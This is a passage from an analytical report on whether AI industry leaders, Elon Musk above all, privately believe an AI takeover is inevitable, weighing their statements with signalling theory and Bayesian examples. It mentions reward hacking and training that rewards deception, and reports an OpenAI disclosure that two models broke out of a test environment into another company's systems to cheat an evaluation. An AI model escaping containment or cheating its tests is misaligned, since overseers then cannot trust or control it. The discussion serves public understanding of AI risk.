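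An AI executive who voices alarm in public might provoke regulators into restricting her company, or persuade them to restrict her rivals as well, and she might turn voters against the whole industry. She may therefore have reason to understate her worry or to exaggerate it, and an outsider can't easily tell which she is doing.

Sometimes a speaker does best to reveal nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who gives no hint of who will get it so that neither leaves. Altman and Hassabis have said only that the risk is above zero. They may have similar reasons for saying no more, since the remark doesn't upset people on either side, whether or not they are worried about the risk.

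People aren't always candid in private. Farrell and Gibbons note that people may write more honest letters of recommendation when the candidate won't read them, but someone speaking privately may still tailor what they say to the listener. The chief executive who confided in Stuart Russell could have done this.

### Costly signals

Actions can be more informative than statements. Macmillan's *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter, explains the theory of *costly signals* that the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. A signal is informative only if some kinds of sender find it easier to send than others do. Spence applied this to education, where a degree can show an employer that someone is able, even if it taught them nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get one.

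Warranties work the same way. Suppose 5% of a good manufacturer's televisions break and 40% of a bad one's do, and that a replacement costs $400. A warranty then costs the good manufacturer $20 per set on average and the bad one $160. If customers will pay $100 more for a television with a warranty, only the good manufacturer will offer one.

An expensive action therefore does not by itself reveal what a developer believes. Suppose a chief executive spends $1 billion on safety research. If someone who thought it was too late would have had as much reason to spend the money, the spending doesn't show that she thinks the risk can be reduced. Such a person may well have had as much reason, since they would get the same favorable headlines and attract the same recruits. The same question applies to every sacrifice the developers have made, including delaying models.

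A belief that it is too late to avert a takeover is especially hard to signal, because it doesn't call for any particular action. It might show in someone's private life, for example if they stopped saving for retirement, but a person who expected AI to make everyone rich might do the same.

### Does fear pay?

Critics who think AI leaders exaggerate the danger assume that warning of it helps sell their products. If so, the people with the most to sell should be the ones giving the warnings. The journalist Garrison Lovely tested this in late 2024 by compiling what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about extinction. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Lovely found that Musk was the only current head of such a firm who had explicitly said that AI threatens human existence.

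Most of the others dismissed the idea or avoided it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, said talk of an AI overlord was overhyped. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, so few people had profited more from the boom than Huang.

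According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

Lovely's comparison is good evidence that giant companies expect to lose more than they gain from talk of extinction, but it is weaker evidence about start-ups. OpenAI was founded to make AI safe, and warnings about the danger helped it win support when it had no product. Lovely accepts that OpenAI probably gained the most from such talk, but he guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015, and a warning can be both sincere and useful to the speaker.

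Lovely also noticed that Altman and Amodei sounded more optimistic as their companies grew. He attributed this mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allowed that their views might have changed. His account is now out of date, because Pichai calls the risk high even though he runs one of the largest companies. But if chief executives generally benefit from sounding reassuring, their warnings are better evidence of what they think than their reassurances are.

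### What a signature commits someone to

People often read a signature on an open letter as a statement of belief. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this with the Future of Life Institute letter that Musk signed in March 2023. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for six months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, who were the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory with links to MIT. They interviewed 21 of the 37 people who contributed, and the others filled in forms.

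Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. They signed because they wanted the field to slow down, or hoped to give companies an excuse for caution, push regulators to act or get the public's attention. Many were more concerned about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies than about extinction. By contrast, the software researcher James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

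This was a small study for a university course, without peer review, and three quarters of the people invited didn't take part. The interviewees also approved how the paper represented them, so they could have softened anything embarrassing. But that can't explain why one of them admitted to disagreeing with almost every line of a letter he had signed.

Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement on extinction that was only one sentence long, which left less room to sign while disagreeing with part of it. Even so, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both have signed it.

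### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much each kind of evidence should change your mind. You start with a *prior*, your probability that a hypothesis is true before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, divided by how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Multiplying your prior odds by this ratio gives your new odds.

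This example assumes a starting probability of 5% that a particular leader privately thinks it is too late to avert a takeover. All the figures in the table are invented, and each row builds on the one before.

| Evidence | Chance of it if the leader thinks it is too late | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says in public that "the risk is manageable" | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 4.5% |
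| A credible report that the leader is afraid in private | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.6% |
| A dated private message saying that nothing can be done | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 74% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 leaders, 50 would think it is too late and 950 would not. The public reassurance would come from 40 of the 50 and 855 of the 950, so 40 of the 895 leaders who give it would think it is too late, which is 4.5%. Nearly everyone in that job says something similar, so hearing it lowers the probability only from 5% to 4.5%.

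The report of private fear is only slightly stronger evidence that a leader thinks it is too late, because a leader who put the risk at only 10% would also have good reason to be afraid. Suppose that 60% of the leaders who don't think it is too late are seriously worried, and the rest are relaxed. Suppose also that credible reports of fear would emerge for 60% of the worried leaders and 10% of the relaxed ones, which averages out at the 40% in the table. A report then raises the probability that the leader is worried but thinks a takeover avoidable from 57% to 84%, mostly by making it less likely that the leader is relaxed. It doesn't help distinguish worried leaders from those who think it is too late, because both are equally likely to be afraid.

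The private message is stronger evidence because few people would write it unless they believed it. The 0.5% chance that someone without the belief would write it allows for jokes, bad moods and attempts to scare a colleague into action. On its own, the message would raise the probability that the leader holds the belief from 5% to 68%. The date also matters because it rules out the possibility that the leader, or anyone else, reconstructed the belief after events had made it look wise.

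Repetition can make weak evidence look strong. Ten articles that have the same dinner as their source count as one report of fear, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by about 58, more than the private message does.

Not every possible statement can be evidence that a leader privately believes it is too late, though people often read reassurance as concealment and alarm as an admission. In the example, saying that the risk is manageable lowers the probability of that belief from 5% to 4.5%, so not saying it must raise the probability, in this case to 9.5%. Weighted by how likely each is, the two results average exactly 5%. If both would raise the probability, the starting estimate should have been higher.

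A suspicious listener could reasonably think that leaders who have given up are keener to reassure the public than those who haven't. Suppose 95% of leaders who have given up would call the risk manageable, compared with 90% of the others. Hearing a leader say this would raise the probability that the leader has given up only slightly, from 5% to 5.3%, while hearing a leader decline to say it would lower the probability to 2.6%. The listener therefore has to decide, before hearing the leader, whether reassurance or the lack of it would be evidence of having given up.

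### How likely is the belief to begin with?

The 5% prior is a guess, and changing it changes the result. The next table applies the same evidence to different starting points.

| Prior | After the public statement | After the report of fear | After the private message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 35% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 6.6% | 74% |
| 20% | 18% | 25% | 93% |

Surveys of AI researchers help somewhat in choosing a prior. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The survey collected no personal information, so respondents had little reason to say what an employer wanted to hear. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 35%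 thought that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly.

Field cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Someone who thinks it is too late to avert a catastrophic takeover would put that chance close to 100%, so such people are probably a small minority of researchers.

These results are limited evidence of what the leaders believe. Neither figure shows whether respondents thought it was too late to act, and a question about catastrophe would miss someone who expected a peaceful handover. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. Both surveys were finished well before the warnings of September 2026, and Field points out that rapid progress can invalidate survey results within a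 few years.

Leaders also differ from typical researchers. They see unreleased models before almost anyone else, which might make them more frightened. But founders tend to think they can solve problems that defeat others, and anyone who believed nothing could be done would have had less reason to start a company. On Field's five-point scale, industry respondents agreed more than any other group that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 against 1.57 for safety researchers, though the industry group had only about 18 people. Priors of 1% and 5% are both defensible, but a reader who starts at 20% needs a reason to think leaders differ so much from their field.

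### Getting honest answers

Social scientists have ways of asking about views that people would rather hide. The simplest is an anonymous survey. A *list experiment* goes further and hides each person's view even from the researcher. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "It is already too late to avert an AI takeover." Everyone reports how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

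That secrecy makes the results very noisy. If individual answers typically vary by about one statement, a survey with 500 people in each group has a margin of error of around 12 percentage points. With five chief executives, split into groups of two and three, the margin would be around 180 points, which is too large for the result to be useful.

Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, proposed another method in 2004, the *Bayesian truth serum*. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to other people's. A person who privately thinks it is too late will expect more people to share her view than others do, so she will expect her true answer to be more common than predicted.

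An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the share of respondents who gave it divided by the average share they predicted (strictly, a geometric average). If 30% say it is too late and the average prediction was 15%, that answer scores log 2, or 0.69. The opposite answer, which 70% gave when the average prediction was 85%, scores −0.19.

Prelec's method also needs a large group and a reward that respondents care about. No research budget could offer the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars enough to risk bad publicity. Anonymity wouldn't protect five famous people very well either, because journalists would try to identify anyone who answered that it was too late. Offering a bet wouldn't solve the problem, since a leader who bet on a catastrophic takeover probably couldn't collect the winnings.

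The methods could work on the people around the leaders. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be enough for a list experiment, and their companies employ many more. If 2% of senior staff secretly thought it was too late, the suspicion that their bosses think so would look far-fetched, but if 40% did, a prior of 5% would look much too low.

### What Exxon's documents showed

People once asked a similar question about Exxon, which cast doubt on climate science in public by stressing how uncertain it was. Journalists published some of the company's internal research in 2015. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared all the available projections that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. They judged 63–83% of the projections accurate.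 On average, the scientists had forecast about 0.2°C of warming per decade, which is close to what happened.

The documents established what Exxon's scientists had told the company, which arguing over its public statements could not have done. They don't fully establish what its chief executives believed, since an executive can read a report and sincerely reject it. ExxonMobil still denies that its public statements contradicted what it knew.

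Like Exxon, AI companies keep emails, board papers and internal forecasts, and lawsuits have already made some of them public, including Altman's 2015 proposal to Musk. But Exxon had practical reasons to study the climate, and its scientists produced temperature projections that anyone could later check against measurements. An AI leader who thought it was too late would have little reason to commission a report saying so, because no business decision would depend on it. The belief might never be written down, so failing to find it in a document is only weak evidence that nobody holds it.

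## What Elon Musk's statements commit him to

Elon Musk has been saying on podcasts since 2018 that he expects people to lose control of AI, so we don't need his private emails to learn his view. If other AI leaders privately expect a takeover, he differs from them in saying so publicly. But accounts of his remarks often fail to distinguish what he said from what his words imply and what an interviewer suggested to him.

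### From the demon to xAI

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". The line was still circulating as a quotation of the day when Afifi-Sabet (2026) used it as a headline. Musk was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong, and in which losing control is itself the bad end.

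In September 2018, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would definitely be outside human control, but that this wasn't necessarily bad. He also said he had spent years trying to persuade people to slow down or regulate AI, that nobody had listened, and that he had become more fatalistic.

His remedy then was for people to merge with the machines. In *Elon Musk*, an Axios interview from that November, he said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into small corners of the world, including cages and zoos. He called this "one possible outcome for us". Neuralink, his brain-implant company, aimed in the long term for a "symbiosis with artificial intelligence".

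In March 2023 Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI. That summer he said xAI would make its AI safe by making it "maximally curious", because a curious machine would find a universe with people more interesting than one without them. Two years later he said on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of annihilating humanity. In July 2025 he said that AI would "most likely" be good, and that he would want to be around to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

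### The statements of 2026

On February 5, 2026, Musk gave an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'* (Ma, 2026) focused on his comments about the national debt, but the interview also contains his plainest remarks about control of AI. In *Elon Musk*, Patel asked whether a small minority of humans would still control the AIs. Musk replied that if humans have, "say 1%", of the combined intelligence, it is difficult to imagine that they will be in charge. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, but didn't say when the human share would fall to 1%. Later he said that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, it would be "foolish to assume" that people could keep control of it. When Patel told him that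 this made him, in some sense, a doomer, Musk said he was just trying to be realistic.

On April 28, the first day of testimony in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026). He also spoke of "extreme concerns" and hoped for a future like *Star Trek*, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*. ABC News reported that the judge had told the lawyers the trial was not about the safety risks of AI.

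Musk's sworn testimony that AI *could* kill everyone deserves little more weight than the same statement on a podcast. Testimony usually deserves more because courts can punish a witness for lying, but no prosecutor could prove that Musk doesn't believe this. The warning also suited his case, since the more dangerous AI is, the more it matters that OpenAI keep its founding promises. Nor can we infer from it how likely he thinks that outcome is, because "could" is true at 1% as well as at 90%.

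Musk made his fullest statement in a July 20 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, which published it on July 23. In August, he addressed the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, and recorded an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which aired in October on the podcast *The Builders*. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) relays an account from the news site The Information that Musk told the Cursor staff AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before anyone else did.

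### Who said what in July

The transcripts of the July interview that circulate online are machine-made, so quotations are worth checking against The Economist's recording. In one transcript of the ten-minute clip, The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a long speech about having created OpenAI appears under the interviewer's name, though only Musk could have said it. The speech opens with the remark that all we can do is try to "minimize the probability of the bad outcome", so that remark is almost certainly his too. In the transcript of the whole conversation, The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, the remark is part of one of his answers.

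Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time, and he answered, "I think it is unlikely." His next remark, that it is hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge, shows he meant that humans were unlikely to stay in control, though the answer alone could mean the opposite. But "unlikely" is still weaker than the title of the clip, which has him saying that humans *will* no longer be in control.

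Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of his earlier estimate of 10 to 20% and asked whether he had changed his view. He said there was still risk and it was "not zero". When she asked again whether he still put it at 10 to 20%, he said that in the long run we're all dead, and talked about the heat death of the universe. He neither repeated the figure nor withdrew it. Yet Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* presents the figure as the assessment Musk offered in the interview, and whoever summarized the clip for the online transcript wrote that he had "maintained" it.

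### The argument

Put in order, what Musk said in July comes to this:

1. AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and will far exceed it in ten.
2. Beings don't rule other beings that are far more intelligent than they are.
3. Nobody can stop the progress of AI.
4. Therefore people will probably not be in control in ten years.

The conclusion more or less follows, but it needs all three premises. If each were independently 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three were true would be only 51%.

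#### Five years

Musk's dates are the easiest part of his statements to doubt. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz calls him an unreliable narrator whose timelines mean nothing. For example, Musk told Patel that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within three years, which traders on the prediction market Manifold thought 19% likely. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI could be smarter than any human by the end of the year, according to Air Mail. By April he was telling the jury that this could happen "as soon as next year", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

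Even if AI takes fifteen years instead of five to surpass the sum of human intelligence, Musk's argument still implies a loss of control, only later.

It is less clear what Musk is adding up, because intelligence has no agreed unit, and ten people who can't do calculus don't add up to one who can. He talked to Patel about "petawatts of intelligence", as if electrical power were the measure. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use about 160 gigawatts. Patel put the world's computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts, about a seventh of that. Musk expects to be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI into space every year by 2031, so on his forecast machines would overtake brains by that measure at about the time he says.

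But the human share would not fall to 1% until AI used about 16 terawatts, more than thirty times the average electricity consumption of the United States. Musk thinks launches from Earth could add about one terawatt a year before rocket fuel ran short, and at that rate reaching 16 terawatts would take sixteen years. Chips may do far more or far less thinking per watt than brains, so this isn't a forecast. It does suggest that "1%" and "a million times" are illustrations, not calculated results.

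#### The chimpanzees

Musk gives two arguments that humans won't be in charge of AI. The weaker is that people with 1% of all intelligence couldn't control the other 99%. But small groups often govern much larger ones. The 650 members of the House of Commons are about a hundred-thousandth of Britain's population, and the rest of the country obeys the laws they pass.

The other argument is about the gap between individuals. A chimpanzee can't pass a law or understand what one is. If an AI stood in the same relation to us, we might not know which of its decisions to object to. This argument is much stronger, but it rests on a single case, and chimpanzees didn't design us. The developers of an AI choose what it learns from, reward some behavior and not other behavior, and can test, copy and delete it. That control might leave us in a better position than chimpanzees are in.

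Musk relies on this difference himself. He told The Economist that it would be vanity to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than he is, but that people can and should try to give it good values. These views are consistent, since parents shape children whom they won't control as adults. But if a developer can train an AI to be curious and truthful, it isn't obvious why the developer can't also train it to accept correction. Musk might say that an AI that had to defer to people it knew were wrong would be living a lie, which he thinks drives machines mad. He didn't make that argument in July, and without one like it, the comparison with chimpanzees shows only that we couldn't control an AI we hadn't trained to accept our control.

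The comparison also raises doubts about Musk's optimism. Patel pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but are not expanding chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but set up protected zones for them instead. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans too. That outcome may be worse than it sounds, since chimpanzees are endangered despite the reserves, and human curiosity has sometimes harmed them. Scientists kept them in laboratories for decades because they found them interesting, and in 1961 NASA put one on a rocket.

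#### No stopping it

"Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," Musk said in July. That is surely true, but it is a claim about one man. He made a similar claim to Isaacson. In the edited Chinese translation published as 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he says that he has never denied the threat to human existence and that no individual can stop the global race alone. The argument requires the much stronger claim that people couldn't stop it even by acting together.

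Musk does seem to believe the stronger claim. He told The Economist that he couldn't see any way to stop the momentum of AI and robots, and cited his own career as evidence. He had helped to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, Anthropic had split off from OpenAI, and Anthropic now led the field, so his efforts had only sped things up. "All roads lead to acceleration of AI," he concluded. But it is not surprising that founding an AI company led to more AI, and this is weak evidence about what a treaty would do.

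Other things Musk said in 2026 weaken any claim that AI development can't be stopped. In the same Economist interview, he said that only the American and Chinese governments have the power to limit the release of a dangerous model, and that the American government should have it. He told Patel that only three companies in the world can cast the turbine blades needed in power stations for data centers. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, its article on the interview, notes that a single Dutch firm, ASML, sells the most advanced machines for making chips. Governments could halt an industry with so few suppliers more easily than most.

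Musk expects China to build its own chip-making machines before long, and he wants to put data centers in orbit, so these bottlenecks may not last. That is a reason to think the chance to stop is passing, not that it never existed. Mowshowitz quotes a similar reply to the Patel interview from Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, who said that people can still call for an international ban on superintelligence and make one more likely, even though it isn't the default outcome.

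### What follows, and what doesn't

If Musk means what he says, he thinks someone will build superintelligence no matter what anyone does, and that people will then probably lose control of it. He also seems to expect AI to take over society. While explaining his taxes, he told Minton Beddoes that his shares give him control of his companies only until AI is "so smart that it's in charge".

He is less clear about whether AI would want to govern humans. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese report on the Isaacson interview, he thinks AI may have little interest in doing so, just as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. Humans might then continue to run their own affairs, but only because AI allowed it.

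This comes close to saying that it is too late to avert a takeover. But Musk said "unlikely", not "impossible", and he accepts that governments have a power that might change the outcome if they used it often enough.

Musk's statements don't commit him to expecting a catastrophe, and he says he doesn't expect one. He said the most likely outcome is an "age of amazing abundance", in which robots provide more than anyone could consume and money no longer matters. A third world war, a terrible pandemic or the AI itself could prevent this. But he has proposals for making the bad outcome less probable, which would be pointless if he thought it was certain.

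#### Rivals as reviewers

Musk's most concrete proposal is that AI companies should review each other's models. The leading companies would hold a call every week or two to discuss safety and security. Before releasing a model far more capable than any other, a company would let its competitors test it for a week or two, without handing over the model itself. If the competitors found a danger and the company did nothing about it, they would alert the American or Chinese government, which could limit the release. Musk wants Chinese companies to take part. He told The Economist that the scheme should start immediately and that six months was a long time to wait.

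He argued that officials can't judge a frontier model but competitors can, and that competitors have every incentive to find fault. His example was Anthropic's Mythos. He said Amazon noticed the model's cybersecurity risks and called the White House. He also compared the scheme to the Motion Picture Association, through which film studios decide which films are suitable for children.

The same incentive could lead a company to exaggerate a danger to delay a rival. Alternatively, companies that review each other every few months might learn to be lenient. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that most of the big developers already share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, though they don't share their unreleased models. xAI isn't a member, so Musk was recommending closer cooperation than the forum involves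 while his own company stayed out of it.

A review before release would also come too late for some dangers. One or two days after the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an internal evaluation. This happened during testing, before Musk's reviewers would have seen the models.

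The proposal is weak evidence of what Musk believes, because it commits him to nothing unless others accept it. By July he had put it to Hassabis but not yet to Amodei. It is also meant for the next few models, not for those of 2036. By his own account, an AI reviewed then would be to its reviewers as humans are to chimpanzees.

#### Truth and curiosity

For the longer term, Musk relies on the AI's character. He derives the rest of his safety plan from xAI's mission to "understand the universe". He argues that an AI must seek the truth to do this, because it can't understand the universe if it is deluded. It must also be curious, and a curious AI would want to see how humanity develops because, as he told Patel, "we're more interesting than rocks". If it eliminated people, it would gain only a few more robots or solar panels and lose everything it could learn by watching them.

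Musk sees a corresponding danger in making an AI lie. His example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take the astronauts to a monolith but also to keep them from knowing about it. HAL decides that it can follow both orders by killing the astronauts and bringing their bodies there. Musk concludes that developers may drive an AI insane if they make it say things it doesn't believe or hold contradictory beliefs.

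Patel objected that truth-seeking about physics doesn't bring good values with it, since excellent physicists worked for the Nazis and the Soviets. Musk said that many of them were stuck in a system they didn't believe in. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because they still built the weapons. Patel also raised *reward hacking*, in which an AI learns to pass its tests by cheating. As the systems improve, they may produce work that people can't check, and training could then reward them for deceiving us. Musk answered that reality is the best test, because a badly designed rocket blows up. But that test wouldn't catch an AI that gets the physics right and lies about what the rocket is for.

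Mowshowitz disputes the argument that an AI would keep humanity because we are more interesting than rocks. He says humanity would have to be more interesting than everything else an AI could make from the same energy and matter. Even if an AI kept us, it could rearrange people to be as interesting as possible, and they might not enjoy that.

Musk didn't claim the plan would work. He told Patel that these were "only probabilities" and that trying was better than not trying. He also described more ordinary research, building "debuggers" that trace an AI's mistake or deception back to the stage of training that caused it. He gave Anthropic credit for its work on this.

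xAI's record makes the plan harder to take on trust. Mowshowitz reported in February that the people who used to be its safety team had left, and that Musk's response was to dismiss such teams as powerless and to say that safety was everyone's job. Landymore points to the occasion when xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself a new Hitler. At the trial, Musk fought to keep xAI's safety record out of the evidence and lost, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026).

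Landymore also finds Musk's reason for racing incomprehensible, because if AI is bound to escape control, it shouldn't matter who builds it first. But the first builder might be able to set the AI's values before it escapes. That gives Musk a reason to win only if he would choose better values than his rivals, and in Landymore's account he didn't tell Cursor's staff that he would. In July he had even praised Anthropic, the leader in the race, and said that nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector".

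### The stop button

In July, Musk said that at times he thinks "we probably shouldn't press" a stop button even if one existed, because he expects AI to bring abundance to everyone. This is a different claim from saying that no button exists, since someone who believes AI can't be stopped may still want it to stop.

The reason he gives is incomplete, because the most likely outcome isn't the only one that counts. Suppose that life as it is now is worth 1 a year, abundance is worth *A*, and extinction is worth nothing. If the risk of extinction is *p*, carrying on is worth (1 − *p*)*A* and stopping for good is worth 1. At a risk of 20%, carrying on is better as long as abundance is at least a quarter better than the present. Anyone who believes in Musk's abundance would clear that easily, so he could consistently refuse to press the button even at the top of his old range. (People who like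 their lives as they are, and whom nobody has asked, could just as reasonably disagree.)

But a button that stops AI can presumably start it again. Suppose that a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and that the good future would otherwise last *T* years. Carrying on is then worth 0.8*AT*, and pausing is worth 10 + 0.9*A*(*T* − 10). Pausing is better whenever *T* is more than 90 years, however large *A* is. People whom AI might have saved would die during the pause. But Musk talks about spreading consciousness to the stars, so he is presumably counting on a good future lasting more than 90 years.

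Musk has favored a pause before, though a much shorter one. When Minton Beddoes brought up the 2023 letter, Musk called himself "one of many signatures on that thing".

### Are the humans of 2036 people or machines?

Some readers of the February interview think that much of the disagreement is about the meaning of words. Musk has for years wanted people to merge with machines. If someone gradually replaced their whole brain with hardware, Musk might well count the result as AI. The "humans with 1% of the intelligence" would then be only those who hadn't upgraded, and the AIs in charge might include our descendants, or even us.

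Musk's contrast between silicon and biology gives this reading some support, since it would count a person's implants as part of the machine. But the reading doesn't fit most of what he says. He told Patel that he wanted to ensure that humans are "along for the ride", a phrase that describes passengers. The AI that he said in July he couldn't control is a machine that his companies would build and that people would have to persuade to care about them, and he didn't mention merging in that interview. Even if some people merged with AI, anyone who declined would still have lost control.

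### Why he sounds calmer

Minton Beddoes told Musk that he used to sound worried and now seemed very relaxed. He still uses many of his old images but has changed his mind about whether they are frightening. The change in the last row comes from IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

| Image | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans as pets | About ten years ago: pet Labradors would be the best we could hope for | "Labradors are pretty happy creatures" |
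| Humans as lesser primates | 2018: pushed into small habitats, cages and zoos | Left alone in the forest or a protected zone |
| Humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts up a computer's main system | 2014: he hoped we were more than that | It could mean that humanity has succeeded |

His factual beliefs may not have changed much. He has expected AI to escape human control since at least 2018. A 10 to 20% chance of annihilation leaves an 80 to 90% chance of something better, so he could have called abundance the most likely outcome in 2025 without changing his estimate. His gloomy testimony in April and his cheerful remarks in July are compatible for the same reason. He also said in July that AI can take him from exhilaration to terror within a day, so some of the difference may be mood.

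Resignation explains more of Musk's statements. He said "you can just sort of be sad about it" or join the club. He agreed when Minton Beddoes suggested that he had decided it was inevitable and would go along for the ride. In EconTalk's *Hubris, Humility, And The AI Revolution With Walter Isaacson* (2026), Isaacson, who spent two years at Musk's side, describes AI builders in general as feeling trapped in a race that none of them can pause. Musk's fatalism in 2018 also supports this reading, because he didn't yet have xAI to defend.

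But resignation doesn't explain why Musk now says he might not use the stop button. Someone who had given up on preventing something he feared would still welcome a way to prevent it. The difference since he asked for a pause is that he now owns a large part of the industry. The July interview was his first long one since he sold shares in SpaceX to the public, based on expected revenue that would come overwhelmingly from AI. The Economist remarked that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". Mowshowitz thinks Musk is looking for a way to justify his actions and sleep at night.

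He may still be sincere. Debaters come to believe the side they have to argue, and Musk has spent three years arguing that xAI should exist. Most likely, he first gave up on stopping AI, then became more hopeful about it once he was building it. We can't tell from his public remarks how hopeful he would be without the shares.

### A secret told on podcasts

Musk has publicly stated the belief about loss of control that people suspect AI leaders of hiding. The closest evidence here of what he says in private comes from the Cursor meeting, where what he reportedly told staff matches what he had told The Economist a month earlier. If anything, he put it more strongly to the staff, calling loss of control "inevitable" after telling The Economist that humans were "unlikely" to stay in charge, though his wording at the meeting reached the public third-hand.

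Musk's two evasions about the 10 to 20% figure could mean he is hiding a worse belief, such as that AI will probably kill us, but it is simpler to suppose that he had no new number or didn't want to spoil an hour and a half of talk about abundance. He had already given that figure on a senator's podcast and told a jury that AI could kill everyone, so he doesn't seem too embarrassed or too cautious to say frightening things.

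Musk's candor is weaker evidence of how openly other leaders would speak. He runs a frontier developer and has kept the job after saying that humans will probably lose control of AI, but he holds more than 80% of the votes in SpaceX, so in practice no one else can dismiss him. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, though he returned five days later. A chief executive whose board can dismiss him has more reason to be careful about what he says.

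## What other leading developers say in public

The other leaders say that people could lose control of AI and that this would be terrible, but unlike Musk, they haven't predicted that it will happen. Since September 2026, several have asked for help slowing down. The table compares their public statements with the five beliefs that "it's going to happen anyway" could express.

| | Someone will build superintelligence | People won't stay in control | Losing control will be catastrophic | I can't prevent it | Nobody can prevent it |
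|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Implied | Contradicted | Implied | Open | Contradicted |
| Dario Amodei | Implied | Contradicted | Open | Partly contradicted | Contradicted |
| Jakub Pachocki | Implied, on the current path | Open | Open | Implied | Contradicted |
| Demis Hassabis | Open | Open | Open | Open | Contradicted |
| Alexandr Wang | Open | Open | Open | Open | Weakly contradicted |

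All five contradict the last belief, but leaders who were hiding it would do so too. The exact wording is more informative.

### Sam Altman

In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That July he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime there ...". Both remarks appear in a collection of alarming quotations compiled by ControlAI, a campaign group, so readers can't tell from it how often he made milder ones.

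Taken literally, the July remark is bleaker than anything Musk said in 2026. But it is half a joke, and "most likely" implies that the outcome could still be changed. That same year, Altman was proposing the lab that became OpenAI, arguing that it mattered who built advanced AI.

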